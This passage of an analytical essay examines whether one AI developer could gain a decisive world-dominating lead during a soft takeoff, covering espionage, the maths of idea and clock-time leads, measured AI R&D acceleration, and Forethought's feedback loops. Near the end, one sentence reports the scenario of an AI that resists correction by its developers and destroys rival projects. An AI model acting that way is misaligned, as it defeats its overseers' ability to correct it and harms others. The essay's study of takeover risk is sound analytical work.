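Kokotajlo's main example of spying was the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project but did not test its first bomb until four years after the United States did. He took this as evidence that a project can stay years ahead even when its secrets leak.

The example is weaker than it looks because much of the delay came from finding uranium and building the reactors and plants to turn it into plutonium. The spies delivered the design, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the American one. By contrast, a thief who copies an AI model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and has enough suitable chips can run the model almost immediately. The comparison is more apt for a thief who lacks the chips, or who wants to develop the next model and not just run the stolen one.

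One of Kokotajlo's readers made a similar distinction between stealing code and learning to use it. In the industrial era, 30 years was plenty of time to understand a stolen technique, but during a takeoff, three years or a few months might be too short for a rival to learn to use the leader's code as skilfully as the leader does. Another reader expected learning to speed up along with everything else, because AI could do much of the testing.

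Kokotajlo now takes theft seriously. In a later interview, he told Rodriguez it was "quite plausible" that China might steal the weights of a leading American model. He said that security experts at the major companies assume Chinese intelligence has already penetrated those companies. He also expects China's government to learn of any secret American breakthrough, just as the Soviet Union knew more about the Manhattan Project than the US Congress did.

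The claim that spying will not speed up much also looks weaker than it did in 2019. Kokotajlo reasoned that AI would improve the tools on both sides, but that human spies would still need years to work their way up inside an organisation. Hackers can steal secrets without that wait. Mills attributes a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models on its website, to unreleased AI models. A rival with similar models could attempt far more break-ins than any team of people. Defenders will also use AI to find their own weaknesses, and Kokotajlo was unsure which side would gain.

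Court cases describe more ordinary ways for secrets to leave a company. Federal prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in a room where executives discussed the company's technology (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, was awaiting his sentence in August for stealing AI trade secrets (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). OpenAI alleges that a departing employee took files on an unreleased product to Apple (Berg, 2026, *Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). Apple claims that an OpenAI executive asked job candidates to bring Apple parts to their interviews, though that dispute concerns consumer hardware, not methods for training AI (Mondaq, *Apple, OpenAI, And High-Tech Poaching*).

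We can't tell from these cases how much escapes, because they include only people who were caught or accused. Most of what moves between companies probably moves without theft. An engineer who changes jobs remembers which approaches worked and which wasted six months, and that knowledge can save a rival a great deal of computing. California's courts refuse to enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* cites lawyers who see companies turning to trade-secret suits because competition for engineers is fierce and other legal protection for AI is limited.

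Employees who change jobs take ideas with them, which makes it harder for a project to hoard its innovations. This happens mostly among the American leaders, which hire from one another, and it is a reason to expect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to stay close together even if all three stop publishing. Chinese developers benefit less from these moves, so the same secrecy could leave the three leaders level while everyone else falls further behind. Kokotajlo's contrast between an economy that leaks innovations and an organisation that keeps them secret therefore needs adjusting, because a company that has to recruit from its competitors leaks more than he assumed. A government project that restricted its staff's movements would leak less, but it would have a smaller pool of recruits.

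### Could the rivals combine?

If the nine followers in the table pooled their discoveries, they would have 90 innovations against the leader's 57. If they also shared nothing with the leader, it would have only its own 12. Kokotajlo raised this objection himself and noted that trade has some of this effect automatically, because a country that refuses to sell its technology also earns less.

He replied that a coalition for sharing AI research would be harder to form than a trade embargo. He thought research progress came largely from rare, gifted people talking face to face, not from millions of small transactions. Christiano disagreed, giving more weight to computing power, energy and data. He expected a coalition to look much like the world economy, in which companies already buy one another's technology.

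Kokotajlo then argued that such a loose coalition could not keep secrets from the leader. One company can, with effort, keep secrets from the rest of the economy, but the rest of the economy can't do the same, because among so many people somebody will always leak or sell secrets to the company. To prevent this, the rivals would need a universal embargo, and anyone with the power to impose one could shut the leader down instead. Otherwise they would have to put a few trusted people in charge of their research. The coalition would then itself be a project, and if it won, one project would still have gained a decisive advantage.

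Christiano asked why the leader should be so much better at spying than everyone else. If it isn't, it has to buy other companies' technology, and it needs something to sell to afford that. Withdrawing from trade rarely protects enough secrets to make up for the lost income, and he saw no reason AI would change this.

Kokotajlo's argument is stronger where knowledge is public. A leader can read every paper its rivals publish for free, and a coalition could stop this only by giving up publishing. Christiano's argument is stronger for services and machines, because their owners can refuse to sell them. Computing power is the clearest case, since chip makers and cloud companies could deny a leader hardware without keeping any research secret.

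Kokotajlo also observed that the second to tenth most powerful countries could defeat the most powerful one if they allied, but they usually don't. He expected some AI projects to ally and end up as two or three blocs of nearly equal strength. That would stop a single project from dominating, but power would be in far fewer hands than at the start.

In 2026 the most visible moves towards cooperation involve the leaders. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies share intelligence about distillation with one another and with cloud providers, so that a follower blocked by one company cannot turn to the next. Such an alliance protects the leading group's secrets from the projects behind it, but does not restrain whichever American company is ahead. Believers in a distributed outcome expect cooperation to do nearly the opposite, by acting as a counterweight to the leader.

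## Does a lead grow or shrink as progress speeds up?

In the example of ten projects, the leader was 7 innovations ahead of each rival after one year and 21 ahead after three. Each rival gained 50 innovations a year, so a lead of 7 equaled about seven weeks of a rival's progress. If every project did research ten times faster, the leader would still have all its secrets, but the same lead would equal only about five days of progress.

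An idea lead is the number of useful innovations that the leader has and its rival lacks. A clock-time lead is the time the rival needs to reach the leader's present position. Kokotajlo confused the two in a 2019 essay. He measured the lead in ideas when he argued that it would grow, and in years when he argued that it would be decisive. He noticed the error a few months later and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. As far as he could tell, none of the readers who had attacked that part of his essay had spotted it.

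### When every project hoards everything

Let A be the number of ideas a project can use. Suppose no project publishes anything, no secrets leak, and a project's pace depends only on how many ideas it already has. Then dA/dt = f(A), where dA/dt is the number of new ideas the project gains per year and f is the same function for every project.

If the follower reaches 1,000 ideas two years after the leader did, then under the rule it progresses from there at the same pace as the leader did, so its ideas at time t equal the leader's at time t − 2. The lead in clock time stays at two years however fast progress becomes.

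A lead measured in ideas grows if projects with more ideas make faster progress. Suppose each project doubles its ideas every year and the leader is one year ahead. In successive years the leader has 200, 400 and 800 ideas, and the follower has 100, 200 and 400. The lead in ideas rises from 100 to 400, but the lead in clock time stays at one year. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that accelerate up the same motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car passes every point three seconds after the first.

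In this case his original conclusion holds, even though his reasoning was wrong. By his conversion, the lead needed to be decisive shrinks from 30 years to 3 when progress becomes ten times faster. A project that stays three years ahead would therefore end up with a decisive lead.

The result depends on the cars being identical. If the leader can do more with the same ideas, perhaps because it has more compute, its lead grows in time as well as in ideas.

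### When most progress is public

Kokotajlo then considered a leader that finds 10 per cent of its new ideas in-house and takes the other 90 per cent from public discoveries. In the car analogy, 90 per cent of the first car's acceleration now comes from a wind that blows on both cars equally. The distance between them still grows a little, but the second car needs less and less time to cover it.

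Suppose the leader has 300 private ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year. The rival needs three years to reach the leader's present position. If general progress speeds up so that the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, it needs 0.3 years, or about 16 weeks. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 private ideas.

A shorter lead might still be enough, because the decisive lead, meaning the lead needed to dominate the world, may shrink too. If a decisive lead is 3,000 ideas, it amounts to thirty years at the old pace and three years at the new one. The leader had a tenth of that lead before the speed-up and still has a tenth afterwards, so it is no closer to dominating the world. This is why Kokotajlo wrote that keeping a 3-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

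The example leaves the leader's stock of secrets fixed, but a real leader would keep adding to it. A small extension of the model shows how much this helps. Suppose each project's in-house discoveries are proportional to the ideas it has, and public discoveries reach everyone equally:

dA/dt = aA + w(t)

Here a is the rate of in-house discovery and w(t) is the wind. Subtracting the follower's equation from the leader's cancels the wind term, so the idea lead L grows only through in-house research: dL/dt = aL. If the leader makes a constant share s of its progress in-house, its idea lead grows by a factor of 10^s while its pace grows tenfold. The table starts from 300 private ideas, a three-year lead and a pace of 100 ideas a year.

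| Share of the leader's progress made in-house | Idea lead at 1,000 ideas a year | Clock-time lead | Fraction of a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 380 | 0.38 years | 13% |
| 30% | About 600 | 0.6 years | 20% |
| 100% | 3,000 | 3 years | 100% |

The clock-time leads are approximate, because they divide the idea lead by the current pace and ignore any further acceleration. The top row matches Kokotajlo's description of a lead that lengthens slightly in ideas but shrinks dramatically in time. If the leader makes 30 per cent of its progress in-house, the pace would have to rise about 2,000-fold before the lead became decisive. At 50 per cent, a hundredfold rise, the top of the range in Christiano's slogan, would be enough. To gain a decisive lead within that range, a leader that began three years ahead would therefore have to make at least half its progress in-house if its closest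 rival hoarded its own discoveries just as carefully.

### What Kokotajlo withdrew, and the replies

Kokotajlo withdrew his claim that a leader had a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for several years of a takeoff. He had weighed the drawbacks of secrecy and the risk of spies against the advantages of being ahead. A leader has its own secrets to use, attracts talent and investment, can lobby for regulations that hold back competitors, and may collect more data as more people use its products. He had thought the lead was, if anything, more likely to lengthen than to shorten. After the correction, he thought the leader's advantages would have to be very strong to overcome the automatic shrinking of the lead.

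He still claimed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a soft takeoff, and that leads of this length are reasonably common today and could plausibly exist in AI. But he admitted that he was confused, because his model now implied that a leader would rarely pull away, while he read history as full of rapid takeovers, with power becoming more concentrated over time.

One reply was that the ability to dominate the world may depend on the idea lead. If so, a shrinking clock-time lead is not reassuring in itself, because a leader with 380 secret ideas is slightly better placed than one with 300. Even then, the correction matters because it shows how slowly the idea lead grows when most progress is public.

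Another commenter argued, as Kokotajlo had in 2019, that leaks and spying may not speed up as much as research does. Kokotajlo still thought this would matter, but did not know whether it would be enough to outweigh the shrinking of leads. He predicted only that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

Kokotajlo makes an exception for a company that does 30 per cent of the relevant research from the start, which he thinks would probably gain a decisive advantage. He gives no calculation for this, but his assumptions allow a rough one. If the Industrial Revolution took 150 years and produced 100 ideas a year, a takeoff modelled on it produces 15,000 ideas in total. A company that finds 30 per cent of them and keeps them secret, while everyone else publishes everything, finishes 4,500 ideas ahead, which is more than the 3,000 it needs for a decisive advantage.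 A company that finds 10 per cent finishes 1,500 ahead, and it would have to find 20 per cent to reach 3,000.

These totals do not depend on the speed of the takeoff unless secrets leak. Suppose each secret leaks after two years, whatever the pace of research. A takeoff at ten times the old pace lasts 15 years, so at any point the company has only its last two years of discoveries to itself. At a hundred times the old pace, the takeoff ends after 18 months, before any of the discoveries made during it have leaked.

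| Share of the world's discoveries that the company makes and hoards | Largest idea lead at 10 times the old pace | Largest idea lead at 100 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 1,500 |
| 30% | 600 | 4,500 |

Both replies are therefore partly right. A company that does 30 per cent of the research could win a very fast takeoff, but in a slower one leaks would probably stop it. Its rivals' secrecy matters as much as its own. If a second company finds 20 per cent of the ideas and keeps them secret, the first finishes only 1,500 ideas ahead of it, half the lead it needs.

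### How much does AI speed up AI research?

AI is the most likely cause of a large speed-up in AI research. The leading companies' measurements of how much it has contributed so far differ, but no careful estimate is close to a factor of ten.

In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives some of the figures. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed work from a person. Google DeepMind's index of Gemini's abilities, which combines 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April,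 up from 0.091 before.

That is an increase of about 30 per cent. It was not statistically significant, so the company could not rule out chance, but there may still have been a modest acceleration. The report also drew on a survey of only 12 senior staff. It attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power, not to help from AI.

Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run Google DeepMind since August, gave the Financial Times a different account. He attributed the faster pace of model development to advances in recursive self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Google will keep human oversight of the process. The interview included no figure for the effect (unwire.hk, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google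 DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督*, 2026).

Google released three more models between the report and the interview, so its research may have sped up. But Kavukcuoglu was promoting a company that wanted to be seen as catching up. Without a newer measurement, the October report is the better evidence.

Anthropic has allowed the closest outside inspection. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the company's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed its staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto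 freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If both estimates are right, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic's own figures from the spring depended even more on the method. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that growth had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, but by 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6.

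Staff give much higher numbers. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they remembered earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

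Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up one task would overstate how much it speeds up research as a whole. METR (2026) analysed an eightfold rise in the average amount of code that Anthropic's contributors produced. Suppose a researcher spends half the day on code and the other half on tasks that AI does not speed up. If coding becomes eight times faster, a day's work takes 56 per cent of a day, so output rises by a factor of 1.8, and even instant coding would only double it.

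The slow half includes much of the judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude carries out a well-specified experiment at least as well as skilled people, but is far worse at choosing which goals to pursue. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that since August Claude has led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work and taken some part in over 90 per cent. If AI learns to choose goals well, the limit in this example disappears. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further over the next 12 months, but it was not confident that it had found every bottleneck.

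If these estimates are right, the companies are no longer speeding up equally. Suppose Anthropic advances at twice the old pace and Google at 1.3 times. In one year Anthropic makes two years' worth of the old progress, and Google needs another six and a half months to reach the same point. No gap that large has opened between their released models, since Google took first place in late October and was four points behind in November. Their true speeds may be closer than the estimates suggest, Google may be gaining from ideas developed elsewhere, or Anthropic's extra progress may be in models it hasn't released.

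### How much frontier progress is private?

There is no direct measure of the share of progress that the leading companies keep private. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that "most research happens within the frontier labs". Companies can publish their in-house research, so the share done in-house is only an upper limit on the share kept private.

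Anthropic's treatment of the METR study is stronger evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish also cited commercial sensitivity and said publishing the details might give others a roadmap for going faster. Anthropic may overrate its secrets, since it cannot know exactly what its rivals have worked out. But it evidently believes it has an idea lead in the methods that speed up research, where a lead would do most to produce further leads.

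METR's finding about compute supports this. Rivals can buy more compute, and outsiders can estimate how much a company has. But if faster growth in compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, the likely causes are better methods, better data and heavier use of AI, which a company can keep to itself. Not all of these improvements come from AI. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic attributed the advances behind Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model in April, to work done without significant help from AI, and withheld the details.

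When a company sells an AI model that helps with research, the model can speed up researchers everywhere, whereas one kept in-house speeds up only its owner. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October that it had not released by the time of METR's report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that one of them, Model 2, scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. thezvi suggests that one plausible reason Anthropic held Model 2 back was the worry that it would accelerate others.

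Outsiders may notice a growing lead late. In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

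All this suggests that the leaders make much more than 10 per cent of their recent progress in-house. But private progress gives a company a lead in ideas only if its rivals haven't made the same progress. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each discover the same training method in the same month and hide it, all of that progress is private and none of them is ahead. Such duplication is probably common, because the three companies build similar models and hire one another's staff. They are more like the two cars on the ramp than the cars in the wind, so a lead of a few weeks would tend to remain a few weeks.

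The model's predictions for developers further behind can be tested against data. If the leaders made only 10 per cent of their progress in-house, doubling the pace would cut a three-month lag to about seven weeks, and a 1.4-fold increase would cut it to a little over two months. If they made all of it in-house and nothing leaked, the lag would stay at three months. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag in general capability has risen slightly, which fits a field where leaders keep their progress to themselves. The AI Security Institute's estimate for cybersecurity has fallen, which fits one where most progress is shared. Both changes are small enough to be measurement error, and distillation could shorten a lag even if the leaders publish nothing.

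## Which projects would lead, and in what?

AI projects can each be ahead in something different. One may write the best software, another may own more chips, and another may have closer ties to its government. Measuring a lead by counting ideas misses these differences, because it treats every innovation as interchangeable and ranks projects on a single scale. What drives the takeoff determines which strength matters most, and this affects both who leads and how many others can keep up.

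### Do different strengths average out?

The commenter who stated the premise of a distributed start in 2021, in response to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, could not imagine all projects ending up in the same place, or even trying to, since they begin with different strengths and in different surroundings. The commenter added a layer of capabilities on top of Kokotajlo's layer of ideas. Each capability rests on one or more fields of expertise, and in each field the easy discoveries come first. Capabilities also compete for the same people and money. Innovation is one of these capabilities, so a project that pursues an unbeatable advantage in a single capability gives up progress in others and may slow its own research.

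Kokotajlo took this to mean that progress would be jumpy. A capability stays poor until some project pursues it successfully, then improves quickly while the easy gains last, and then levels off. He partly agreed, but suggested that the jumps might not matter much for the balance of power. If taking over the world requires many capabilities, a project that is ahead in some will be behind in others, and by the law of large numbers the differences may average out, leaving the projects with roughly equal power. He was unsure about this and thought it important to forecast.

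The averaging works well only if a project's strengths are unrelated to one another. Suppose two projects typically differ by 10 points in each of 25 equally important capabilities, and chance decides which is ahead in each. Their average scores will typically differ by about 2 points. But if a quarter of the variation comes from something that helps with every capability, such as more chips, the typical difference is about 5 points, and adding more capabilities barely reduces it.

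Averaging also gives no protection if a lead in one capability is enough for a decisive advantage. The commenter distinguished a "broad" decisive advantage, across many capabilities, from a "tall" one, an overwhelming lead in a single important capability. Sotala's AI with its one unstoppable weapon has a tall advantage. The more capabilities there are, the more likely some project is to gain a tall advantage. If each of 25 capabilities has an independent 5 per cent chance of giving some project an overwhelming lead, the chance of at least one such lead is about 72 per cent.

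### How the leading developers differ

The leading companies differ in many of the ways the commenter expected. Google has a search engine, a phone operating system and data centres full of chips it designed, and its researchers have long been strong in applying AI to science. OpenAI built its business on ChatGPT, a chatbot for the public. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and programmers. Chinese developers have fewer chips and have become good at using them efficiently. Even models with similar scores suit different work. In *AI #197*, thezvi judged that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and kept using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most things.

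But the models themselves have not diverged much, because their developers keep pursuing the same gains. Some of the best evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since 2023. OpenAI had published the same measure for its own models two weeks earlier. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. It doesn't capture what a model gains from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

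OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Nearly all of that rise came from reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, rose from 130 to 140.5, also with no change in loss. In 2026 pretraining began to improve quickly again at both companies. METR estimated that OpenAI's loss was falling 4 to 10 times as fast as before, and Anthropic's fell from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2. These figures are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

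This is the jumpy progress Kokotajlo described, with a burst of easy gains from reinforcement learning and a later one from pretraining. But both companies had the same bursts at about the same times. When one developer succeeds with an approach, the others learn that the easy gains are there. The commenter expected projects to specialise, but the leaders mostly haven't specialised in what their models can do. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on the index and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, though Anthropic had tested its own model under more favourable settings.

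The gap between unreleased models may be larger. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3, further ahead of Fable 5.2 than Fable 5.2 is of OpenAI's best public model. OpenAI also has a stronger unreleased model, but no score for it on the same index is public.

The companies' chips, revenue and relations with governments have not converged in the same way. Strengths in these areas are also the least likely to be offset by weaknesses elsewhere, because more money or compute helps a project with almost everything else.

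### What decides how many stay at the front?

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021) presents a model with a module on whether machines with high-level intelligence would be "distributed by default". "By default" means that no Manhattan Project-style effort gathers most of the world's AI research in one place. The number of leading projects then depends on several economic and technical factors, which Martin and Eth took partly from Yudkowsky's 2013 paper.

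High fixed costs reduce the number of projects, because a newcomer has to pay them before it can earn anything. The final training of a model is a smaller barrier than it looks. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some of these advanced the frontier. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically achieve about 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

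Many companies could afford that. It is about 0.2 per cent of the $70.7 billion in commitments that Anthropic had due within a year. Much of the rest is for running models for customers, a cost that grows with sales and so doesn't keep newcomers out. The barrier is the cost of learning what to put into the final run, which includes failed experiments, generated training data and skilled staff.

Large returns to hardware also favour a few leaders, because a leader can spend its profits on more chips and pull further ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how abilities have risen with compute in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling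 of the ratio adds only about three months. A much poorer rival would therefore find the leaders' hardware advantage hard to overcome, but hardware separates rivals of similar size quite slowly.

Easy imitation, however, narrows leads, since a laggard can copy what it could not have discovered. The actual Chinese lag is about seven months, not 13, and the Institute for Progress attributes most of the difference to distillation. ChinaTalk uses the cycling term "drafting" instead, because a follower also benefits from the leader in other ways. For example, leading companies pay high prices for new sets of training tasks, which the sellers often offer to others months later for much less.

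Some abilities are easier to imitate than others. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, but a customer who uses a model for programming still sees which files it edits and which tests it runs. A follower can train on those actions and check the resulting code automatically. This helps explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro could beat every other model on a coding benchmark while trailing far behind in scientific research. MiniMax's distillation campaign, which accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February, also targeted programming by AI agents.

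A project that relies on the leader's discoveries also slows down when the leader does. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks to work on safety. ChinaTalk argues that such delays would shrink the United States' lead over China less than people expect. That reasoning doesn't apply to OpenAI and Google, which can make their own discoveries and are only weeks behind, so the pause is more likely to change the order among the American leaders.

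Trade in components has a similar effect to imitation. It is easier because the leading developers share a design, so the same data and training tasks are useful to all of them. They may also trade access to whole models. *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that most of Google DeepMind's staff use Anthropic's models under a deal that gives Anthropic compute. If so, the company with better research tools and the company with more chips would each supply what the other lacked, and both would stay at the front.

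Finally, leaders may absorb or eliminate laggards, which Martin and Eth think is more likely when projects believe they are in a race. Absorption can happen without a formal merger. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, which had recently been training models close to the frontier, and Inflection dropped out of the competition. Martin and Eth also consider the possibility that an AI that resists correction by its developers could destroy rival projects through actions that an AI under control would not take.

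A faster takeoff weakens most of the forces that keep many projects near the lead. If the leader speeds up while imitation and retraining take as long as before, a follower's copy is further out of date by the time it is finished.

### Three feedback loops

Who leads also depends on which part of its own development AI speeds up. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods that produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which builds the machines that print chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories.

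Each loop has a delay before an improvement helps produce the next one. Forethought also estimates how likely each loop is to sustain accelerating progress by itself, and how much further it could raise "effective compute" before reaching physical limits. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
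|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | About 65% | About 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 10^5 times, using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects AI to automate software first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the training data themselves. Chip research comes next, since much of its expertise passes from master to apprentice outside the AI companies, and production comes last. Earlier feedback loops keep running when later ones start, so the chance of acceleration rises to about 75 per cent with the first two and about 90 per cent with all three. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

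A loop accelerates if doubling research effort more than doubles output, because the improved AI can then contribute more than twice as much research, and the next doubling comes sooner. Let r be the number of times output doubles for each doubling of total research effort. In a simple model where AI does all the research, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. For software, Forethought cites a central estimate of r = 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At r = 1.2, each doubling is about 11 per cent quicker than the last, but at r = 0.8, which is also within the range, each takes about 19 per cent longer and the initial burst fades.

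The feedback loops favour different leaders. If better software alone is enough to drive progress, the advantage goes to whoever already has the most chips and the best algorithms. Forethought thinks this would most likely happen in the United States, and that power could end up concentrated in one company. If progress also needs better chips, the owners of the semiconductor supply chain gain influence, and many of them are in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If progress needs many more chips, mining, construction and energy production matter as well. Forethought expects China and the Gulf states to play a larger part in that case, because they can expand their industry quickly and have more permissive regulations.

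Involving more countries does not necessarily produce more rivals. ASML is the only company that makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Each could delay everyone who depends on it, but neither builds frontier AI. A chip technology loop would therefore give more organisations the power to block the leader, but not the means to replace it.

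The software loop may already have begun, since AI probably accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. In September, Infobae reported that the company had counted more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform. A project with more chips can run more such agents. But in a statement published by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

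A software loop would not automatically widen the gap of a few weeks between the American leaders, because a round of training takes longer than that. A rival three weeks behind would be well into its own round when the leader finished. For one company to pull far ahead, the rounds would have to become much shorter than the gap, or the leader would have to gain more from each round. Some improvements after pretraining take only days, so shorter rounds are possible.

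Forethought also sketches three scenarios that combine the loops. In the gradual one, software and chip technology cannot sustain acceleration by themselves, so progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up as robots build more factories. In the bumpy one, software increases effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows, and industrial expansion takes over. In the rapid one, software increases effective compute at least a millionfold within months, which shortens the delays in making chips.

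A soft takeoff most resembles the gradual scenario. If change is gradual because AI needs new factories to keep improving, the same need draws in many countries and companies. People who expect a distributed outcome rarely make this argument. The bumpy scenario supports their view less because, although it may take years overall, a company could gain a large lead in the early software phase and use it to win control of the chips and factories that matter later.

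### Chips against ideas

Progress in a software loop depends on both chips and algorithms, and the same project may not lead in both. Google owns its data centres, while Anthropic rents compute from Google and others. But IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports McCandlish's view that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. He added that this is an informed guess, because Anthropic cannot see its competitors' training data.

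Kaplan argues that recent gains in what models can do have come mostly from better algorithms. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, even if it placed no limits on its own research. Estimates from outside Kaplan's company also give algorithms a large role. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess that algorithms account for 60 to 80 per cent of progress, with more training compute and better data making up the rest.

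Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's Claude models, but not necessarily the strongest. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 10^26 operations. The models that held first place may therefore have needed more compute than the typical one.

Chips still matter. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test ideas and generate training data. A small final training run may depend on thousands of experiments that showed how to make it small. If so, compute affects who makes a discovery first more than who can use it afterwards.

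Some ideas also work better at a large scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the transformer, whose advantage over the design it replaced grows as models get bigger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that saves only about 10 per cent of the compute in a tiny training run but three quarters of it in a run 100,000 times as large. A project with few chips could test such a technique, see little benefit and abandon it.

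Davidson concludes that this makes a software loop slightly less likely, since a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips cannot keep moving to larger scales. He thinks the effect is small because he guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time. Even if he is right about the loop, projects with more chips still have an advantage in using ideas that depend on scale.

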